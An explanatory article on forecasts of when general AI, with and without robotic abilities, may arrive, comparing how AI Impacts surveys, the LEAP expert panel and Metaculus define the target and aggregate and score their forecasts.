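# When General AI Might Emerge from Language Models and Robotics, and Why Its Consequences Are Hard to Predict

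## What counts as general AI, with and without a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The term spread among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some of them felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks. Deep Blue, for example, had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tells this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. It helps explain why the definition is so loose, since researchers could use "general" to object to narrow systems without specifying how general a system had to be.

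People now mostly discuss general AI in connection with systems that grew out of chatbots. These systems handle text, images and code, but a large part of the world's paid work is physical, such as lifting patients, wiring houses and cleaning kitchens. A forecast of general AI can therefore refer to a system that does what a person can do at a computer, or to strong general AI, which also does physical work through robots. ("Strong" here refers to the range of work, not to the philosophical claim that a machine has a mind.) An economy that had automated only desk work would look very different from one that had also automated its building sites and hospitals.

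### From predicting text to moving things

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, checks the probability it gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens before it) over the whole body of text. A network that does this well on chemistry textbooks has to learn regularities of chemistry, though researchers dispute how deep these regularities go. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

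A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

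An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program lists the tools the model may use, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model still predicts tokens, but it can call a tool by writing a short piece of structured text. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. An agent asked to fix a bug may open a file, change a line, run the tests, get an error message and try again, for minutes or hours.

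A robot adds a body to this loop. It takes input from cameras and joint sensors and outputs motor commands, often many per second, because a moving arm can't wait for a long computation. Some robots run a robot foundation model, a network that learns from data on many robots and tasks to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Language models can learn from the huge amount of text on the internet, but the internet has no comparable supply of data on physical skills such as how hard to push a plug into a socket. Friction and soft materials also make the same movement produce different results from one attempt to the next. A robot's mistakes can be more serious and harder to reverse. A software agent that breaks a program can usually restore the earlier version, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil near a child may cause a burn that can't be undone.

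### The targets that forecasters aim at

Five targets recur in forecasts of general AI. Two come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about both of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a definition that excludes physical work. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions about a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one.

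| Target | What the machines must do | Standard of comparison | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Human workers | Yes by the wording; respondents may not have pictured it |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Human workers | Yes |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional | No |
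| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | Four tests on a screen | Fixed pass marks | No |
| "General" AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, one of them with robot hands | Fixed pass marks that at least some people can reach | Yes, through a single task |

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Full automation of labour applies the same test to occupations. Read literally, both definitions include physical work such as bricklaying. Both questions also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither milestone requires that anyone has bought the machines.

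In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating occupations was about seventy years later than the date for tasks, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives a gap of 56 years for the December 2024 round. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ. One of their guesses is that people picture physical manipulation when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. The order of the questions gives this some support, because just before the question on full automation, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and most of those jobs need a body.

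Another answer from the same respondents is evidence against this explanation. When they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third, but no building or repair trade reached the top five. If the difficulty of robotics were the main reason for the later date, one would expect more respondents to name those trades. There are other possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, some respondents may have read "automation" as adoption despite the instruction, and thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious.

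The initials HLMI also have different definitions in different surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, used the "every task" wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "human-level machine intelligence" for the main sample of a 2019 survey, defining it as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is much easier to meet, because machines can fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks and need only outperform the median paid worker at the rest.

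Specialists mix these up too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at one point present the results of Grace and colleagues as if the survey had used a third wording, about doing "most human professions" as well as a typical human. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, a requirement the survey's instruction rules out.

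People who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks still argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* Under LEAP's definition, a system could qualify without being able to open a door, but it would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI lagged could therefore delay the date by years.

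Metaculus avoids the word "most" by naming tests. For the weakly general system these are a conversation test, a set of pronoun puzzles that call for common sense, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general system has to meet harder conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the Metaculus question, gives as follows:

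- **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges know how to ask awkward questions and try to unmask the machine.
- **Robotics.** With suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help.
- **Knowledge.** On a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it gets at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
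- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

One unified system has to do all this, so a combination of specialised programs would not count. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or name the parts of the car as it builds.

A public demonstration of all four abilities settles the question, as does a credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Metaculus could therefore declare that general AI has arrived without a public demonstration of a robot building the car.

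80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, finds this definition too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind and an AI able to do any remote job might still fail to build the model car. The definition is also too loose, because none of its four tests covers long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could pass them all while being unable to hold most remote jobs. The robotics condition is also a weak measure of physical work. Building a model kit takes dexterity and patience, but the robot can do it at a table with no one nearby, so success would be weak evidence that it could do roofing or nursing. A Metaculus date for "general" AI is thus a date for something between general AI without a body and general AI with one, since the definition requires only one physical task.

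### A capability, its use and its effects

Forecasters also differ over which event their dates refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then products and workplaces come to depend on it. Finally, productivity, employment or the balance of power between states changes measurably.

In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right. If a laboratory had a system in 2030 that did every part of an accountant's job better than accountants do, firms would still have to check it, insure it, rebuild their software around it and decide who is responsible for its errors. Many would reduce staff only as people retire, so employment figures might barely change until the mid-2040s.

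The length of these gaps is hard to predict. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite that history but give reasons to doubt it will repeat: software reaches users over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. The first two reasons apply much better to desk work than to robots, which have to be manufactured. A laboratory robot that can wire a house won't change the demand for electricians until factories have produced many like it. The delay between capability and effect is probably longer for strong general AI, unless AI also speeds up the building of factories.

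People who disagree about AI's effects may disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow from it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US workers with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Only 5% of the US workers thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs, while over half of Anthropic's staff thought so about their own. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups differ more over what AI will be able to do than over what that would mean for jobs, although Anthropic's staff are hardly typical of optimists in general.

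### How to read a forecast date

A forecast such as "2030" usually stands for a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The median is the date when the curve reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates when it reaches 25% and 75%.

In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median forecast of April 2030, with a lower quartile of October 2026, an upper quartile of April 2038, and a 1.7% probability of a date after 2199. The forecast has changed since. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date before October 2026 and a 25% chance to one after April 2038, so they thought the date was as likely to fall outside that range as within it. The forecast was also more spread out on the late side, with three and a half years between the lower quartile and the median and eight between the median and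 the upper quartile. This is common in forecasts of this kind, because a technology that doesn't exist yet may still be decades away but can't arrive in the past.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Their 50% date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's answer. Their 25–75% ranges show how unsure the respondents were about the future, so a larger sample would not narrow them.

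Some dates hold only if the event happens at all. The LEAP experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, on the condition that it does, a median year of 2050. A hurried reader will take this as even odds by 2050. For a single forecaster with those two beliefs, the chance is lower:

P(by 2050) = P(this century) × P(by 2050, if this century) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The other 60% consists of 40% for the years from 2050 to 2100 and 20% for no AGI this century. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime after 2050, when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, but the two published numbers are not enough to determine the year. If the forecaster had given only a 45% chance of AGI this century, no year before 2100 would have even odds, yet the conditional median could still be 2050. For a whole panel, the 40% is approximate because 80% and 2050 are each the median of many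 answers and may come from different people. The Metaculus curve left so little probability for "very late or never" that its median was practically unconditional, so comparing it with LEAP's 2050 without adjustment makes the two groups look closer than they are.

A percentage may also be a forecast of the panel's opinion rather than of the event itself. LEAP's 80% is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. According to a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute issued a correction about another of the panel's questions. Its report had given 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panelists would say that the state of AI most resembled that scenario. An expert who thought rapid progress very unlikely could have given the same number if they expected about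 a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario.

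## What surveys of researchers and expert panels predict

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times, asking nearly the same questions each time. In 2016, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. By the end of 2024, the date for even odds had moved up to 2042.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
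|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved twelve years closer in the 2023 survey. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed whom it asked. Up to 2022, it invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. In 2023, it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, some of which cover AI more broadly. Because the 2024 survey used the same venues as the 2023 survey, the further five-year shift between them is better evidence that researchers changed their minds.

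AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If researchers have kept moving their forecasts earlier since then, 2042 is probably later than the year they would give today.

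### Why tasks and occupations came out 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds that every task could be automated by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The order of the dates is stranger than the gap between them, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The blogger Zvi discussed the results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

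However, Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Two large random groups should hold similar opinions, so the difference must come from the questions and their context. Possible causes include the word "occupation", which may bring physical work to mind, and the particular jobs that respondents had to consider first.

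The 69-year gap comes partly from comparing the two curves at the 50% mark. At the 10% mark, the dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, only ten years apart. The HLMI curve then took 20 years to climb 40 percentage points, while the full-automation curve took 79 years, rising about half a point a year. At that rate, if the average answer had been five points higher, the 50% date for full automation would have come about a decade sooner. In 2047, the curves were at most 40 points apart, because HLMI was at 50% and full automation had already reached 10%. That is still a large disagreement between two groups who were asked nearly the same thing, but it is smaller than the 69-year gap suggests.

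Each question also came in two forms. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the term "fixed-probabilities" for the form in which respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Other respondents got the "fixed-years" form, which gave them set dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead, and asked for a probability for each. People given set dates tend to make later forecasts, perhaps because the fixed-probabilities form leads respondents to assume that the chance will reach 90% at some point. AI Impacts has used both forms in every round and pools the answers, so its published date falls between the dates the two forms would give separately.

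### How thousands of answers become one date

The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution. Curves of this family start at zero in the present and rise towards 100%, with one parameter for the shape and one for the scale. Two parameters can't usually pass through three points exactly, so the fitted curve is the one that comes closest. The average of all n curves at a date t is then:

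F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so the method cannot represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

An average also gives confident respondents more influence than a median would. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the median is 10%.

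In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. He pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, gave the two questions equal weight, and reported the median expert. That expert gave full automation, of tasks or occupations, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. The same set of answers can therefore yield a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048, depending on which question an analyst counts and how they combine the replies.

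In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts called its own headline date for high-level machine intelligence biased, because it left out the later dates that respondents gave for full automation. The press has still mostly quoted that date.

### Physical and mental milestones

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, so they show whether researchers expect robots to lag behind software. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that researchers gave even odds that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop worker within about six years. They gave the same odds for assembling any LEGO set within a little over eight years and for doing mathematical research within 43 years.

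In 2023, respondents gave AI even odds of doing most of the 39 listed tasks within ten years, including the laundry and LEGO tasks. They gave it even odds of physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, and of writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, including doing the research, within 19. The longest estimates were again for mathematics, at 22 years for proving theorems good enough for a top journal and 27 for solving a famous open problem, as VentureBeat reported at the time.

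These researchers seem to have expected open-ended tasks to take longer to automate, whether or not the tasks were physical. Folding laundry and assembling LEGO are repetitive and can be done on a table, while an electrician has to cope with whatever is behind the wall of a particular house, and a mathematician has to find a new idea. This fits the answers on which occupations would be automated last, where computing and science ranked above the building trades. It fits less well with the suggestion that physical work explains the late date for full automation. However, the list contains only a handful of physical tasks, and wiring one new house is much easier than working as an electrician in old ones.

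Forecasts for mathematics have since moved earlier. The 27-year figure implied that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by about 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040, though its question was easier to satisfy because AI only had to "substantially assist" in a solution. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

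### A standing panel with a different mix of experts

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, that panel, LEAP, returns to the same people about once a month with new questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute can see individuals change their minds. The institute also chooses its experts more broadly. The 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also polls about 60 superforecasters, people with a tested record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and over a thousand members of the public.

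The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates its panel gave for AGI in the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that is on sale and beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that the panel will recognise such a system before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Without that assumption, a forecaster who held the experts' median views would put the chance at 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

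The LEAP panel's date for AGI is eight years later than the AI researchers' 2042 date for HLMI, and would be later still without the condition, even though LEAP's definition looks easier to meet. HLMI must handle physical tasks and cost less than human workers, whereas LEAP's AGI need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of other tasks and can cost five times as much as a worker.

The presence of so many economists and policy researchers probably doesn't explain the panel's later dates, since Murphy and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the four kinds of expert in its early waves. The method of combining answers is a more likely explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median panelist's answer, while AI Impacts averages everyone's curves, and Adamczewski's reanalysis showed how much later the researchers' own dates look when one takes the median expert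 and counts both questions. The requirement that most panelists agree may also add a few years, since people could still be arguing about whether a system qualifies long after it exists.

The panel expects much faster progress on tasks with a clear measure. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups evidently expect AI to manage a day of programming well before it can do every desk job in the economy.

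None of this includes robots, which the institute covered in a separate wave. LEAP has produced one forecast about a physical job that machines already do commercially. Driverless cars made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected them to make 20% by 2030, while the public expected 12%. This forecast is as much about adoption as about ability, because reaching 20% would require firms to build the cars and cities and states to allow them. It also covers only one job, on mapped streets, so a person could accept it and still doubt that robots will soon look after children or repair roofs.

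### What respondents expect to follow

The same surveys also covered consequences, on which opinions varied even more. Respondents in 2016 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. These answers put most of the probability on an acceleration that takes more than two years to arrive, which is much slower than in scenarios where general AI transforms the world almost at once.

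In the December 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18%, which indicates that a minority gave much higher estimates. AI Impacts noted that 68% of participants in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

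LEAP panelists rate AI on a scale from the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. In spring 2026 the experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, a "technology of the century". They gave 24% to an effect on the scale of agriculture, 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% or so to anything smaller. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average rating had risen by only 0.2 of a level for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

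### Whether current methods are enough

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive don't show how people expect it to be built. In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Sceptics have since cited the figure as evidence that general AI is far off.

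The methods have changed since 2025, when "scaling" still suggested larger networks and more text. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The report likewise describes this kind of scaling as running into limits of data and computing power, and says developers have shifted towards reasoning and towards spending more computation while a model works on its answer. Someone who answered "unlikely" in 2025 could count that shift as proof that scaling had been insufficient, but a colleague could equally call it another form of scaling. Answers to the AAAI question can't show which of them is right, because "current approaches" meant whatever each respondent had in mind that year.

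The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small and the question differs from the AAAI's, so the drop from 76% to 52% is weak evidence that researchers have become less doubtful about current methods.

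People who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily think it is far off. Of the same 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Another question found that 52.4% see a need for a breakthrough. The two groups add up to more than 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must belong to both. But these could all be people who said that AGI already exists, and who perhaps understood the two questions differently. The published totals therefore don't show how many respondents, if any, expect a breakthrough to lead to AGI within five years.

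### How far to trust the answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take its survey. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum discussion of the results, one reader worried that researchers with no interest in the dangers of AI had ignored the invitation. The reader suggested inviting 4,000 people at random instead and paying them $100 each. The survey's team had offered $100 the year before, and if anything fewer people replied.

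Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily have declined because of the questions on extinction. A response rate of around 10% is to be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page. The most-skipped question, which asked when the job of AI researcher could be automated, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or something similar, 5%, as everyone else.

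This is a good answer to the charge in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but most of it concerns risk, not dates. There is less evidence on dates, and the known biases don't all point the same way. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a fuller sample would probably have given an earlier year. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Sarma and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction that a higher response rate would not correct, since people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it from the start.

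LEAP offers a rough check on this last worry. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its superforecasters for their accuracy, not their interest in AI, and their date was three years earlier than the experts', so optimism within the profession can't fully explain dates around mid-century. But superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions that closed within a few years, and neither group has a record on questions like this one. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She argues that they are worth collecting because governments already act on some guess about AI when they regulate it or leave it alone, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding.

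LEAP has also had a design problem. In one question, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match, with no "none of these" option. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, close to AGI or AGI outright. That seems overstated, but the scenario did have AI doing fairly standard tasks that people did in homes and factories in 2025, which is a lot to expect of robots in five years. The wording "best match" partly meets the objection, since a panelist who expected less would still pick "slow" as the nearest option. But the answers then can't distinguish between a world with capable household robots and one in which AI has barely advanced, because "slow" covers both. Offering only scenarios that assume substantial progress may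 also have nudged people towards expecting it.

The institute's misreported figure of 23% for the "rapid" scenario came from this same question. According to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal helped expose the error, and the institute then reworded both its report and its forum post. The older version still circulates. In a December blog post, for example, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave the 23% as the average expert's own probability of rapid progress.

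## Dates from forecasting platforms, company heads and sceptics

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, the website whose two questions on general AI use fixed tests, so its forecasters are neither a sample of a profession nor a selected panel. Each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates and can change it at any time. The site combines the curves into a "community prediction", and newspapers usually quote its median date.

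### From 1,900 curves to one date

Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast curve, numbers the curves from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight, so a few dozen people reacting to a new AI model can shift the date noticeably. By default, the site also withdraws any forecast not updated for 10% of the question's life. This question runs for almost 180 years, so a forecast can stand for about 18 years before it is withdrawn, and until then only the weighting limits its influence.

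As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the site scores a date forecast by the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the date when the event happens. This rule is "proper", which means that people who want the best expected score should report what they believe. The yes-or-no version shows why. Someone who believes the chance is p and reports q expects a score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and this is highest when q = p. A cruder rule, which paid out whatever probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, would reward exaggeration. For the chance of rolling a six, a report of 5% would earn more on average than the honest 17%.

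Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could game a question such as whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030. Only a "yes" can settle that question early, so they would predict nearly 100% at first and lower their forecasts towards the end.

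The same rule removes almost all of the reward on the general-AI questions. Metaculus opened the question that includes robotics in August 2020 and will close it in December 2199. If someone joins in October 2026 and the event happens four years later, those four years are about 2.2% of the question's life. Even the best curve the site allows, worth 183 points at every moment, would earn about 4 points, compared with a median score of 14 on questions whose answer is a date or number.

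This doesn't give anyone a reason to lie, because honesty is still the best strategy, if only slightly. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares the site's forecasters to Wikipedia editors, who contribute because they enjoy it. But forecasters have little reason to spend a week on the evidence, and they won't find out for years whether they were wrong. The site's good record, which includes beating about 98% of entrants in a 2024 forecasting contest, comes from questions that resolve much sooner.

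Larger rewards can also cause problems. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) pointed out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments gave people reasons to withhold information and to distort their probabilities for a better chance at one of the few prizes. Metaculus changed its prize formula in 2024, but it can pay prizes only after a tournament ends, so they help little with a question that stays open until 2199.

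Prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, have a similar difficulty with distant dates. If safe savings earn 4% a year, a share certain to pay $1 in 24 years is worth only 39 cents today. Unless the market pays interest, its price will understate the probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post on scoring rules, suggests using short-term markets to find out who forecasts well, then paying those people a flat fee for long-range forecasts. LEAP's use of superforecasters is similar. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. An organiser can score these predictions immediately, but a group that shares a mistake would also score well.

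### Two questions since 2020

The user Anthony (2020) opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The table gives the medians from surviving copies of the site and from press reports. The February 2026 copy is from Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI, with robotics |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
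| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | not available |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | not available |
| February 2025 | not available | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | not available | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The steepest fall in the weak date came around the release of ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that the date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed with the question still open. A median should come too early about half the time, so this miss alone doesn't show that the forecast was poor. From October 2025 to July 2026 the weak date moved later month by month, staying roughly two years away. By late October 2026 it was less than a year away.

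The forecast date for general AI moved three years later during 2025 and has since moved most of the way back. Some individual forecasters changed their dates in a similar way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a forecasting company's comparison of people who had published at least two dated forecasts, names several who moved their dates later during 2025 and only one who moved earlier. Everyone in the comparison who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The post also warns that forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now, which applies to Metaculus as well.

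In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus put the lower quartile for the weak system at 23 September 2026, about a month before the copy was made. Forecasters were in effect giving a 25% chance that a system had already passed the tests. Some may not have updated their old forecasts. Others may believe that an existing model qualifies and that the site will recognise it later, since Metaculus can settle a question long after the date it records as the answer.

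The gap between the two questions reflects more than the time robots need to catch up, because the general system must also pass a harder conversation test, and tests of knowledge and programming that the weak system doesn't face. The gap shrank from five years and eight months in October 2025 to three years and two months a year later, but that doesn't necessarily mean forecasters became much more confident in robotics. Language models do best at written exams and short programming problems, so the conversation test and the model car are probably the conditions that forecasters are waiting for. The medians don't show how much of the gap is due to each.

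In another question on the site, forecasters gave a median of 28 months between the weak system and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Counted from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for a system that can assemble the car. Forecasters may therefore see robotics as a serious bottleneck. The evidence is weak, though, because only 357 people answered that question and medians can't strictly be added. When the forecast curves stretch far to the right, the true median of the sum is usually later.

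### Why Metaculus is earlier than LEAP

In October 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave a 75% chance that general AI, with a robotics test among its requirements, would arrive by October 2036. A forecaster with the median views of LEAP's experts would give only a 20% chance by 2039 to AI that does no physical work. The Metaculus target sounds harder because it includes robotics, yet the crowd expects it sooner.

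Timing explains a little of the gap of about twenty years between LEAP's experts and Metaculus. The experts answered in April and May, and Metaculus still showed February 2033 in June. Its forecast has moved by only two years since then.

Who answers the question probably explains much more. Two groups of proven forecasters have answered the Metaculus question, or one with the same definition, outside the site. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of general AI by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Part of this gap of almost two decades is due to new developments, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had itself given considerably later dates in 2022. But in 2026, after years of experience with chatbots, LEAP's superforecasters still said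 2047. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus are likely to resemble Samotsvety more than the tournament's superforecasters.

The targets also differ in difficulty, and the Metaculus one is easier even though it includes robotics. It requires one physical task and three tests on a screen, while LEAP's requires a product that covers nearly all the work of every desk occupation. LEAP's experts expect AI to manage day-long programming tasks by 2030, so their forecasts for narrow, measurable work are not far from those of the Metaculus crowd. Some doubt that the Metaculus tests are enough for general AI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whatever resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI, but only a handful of people had traded.

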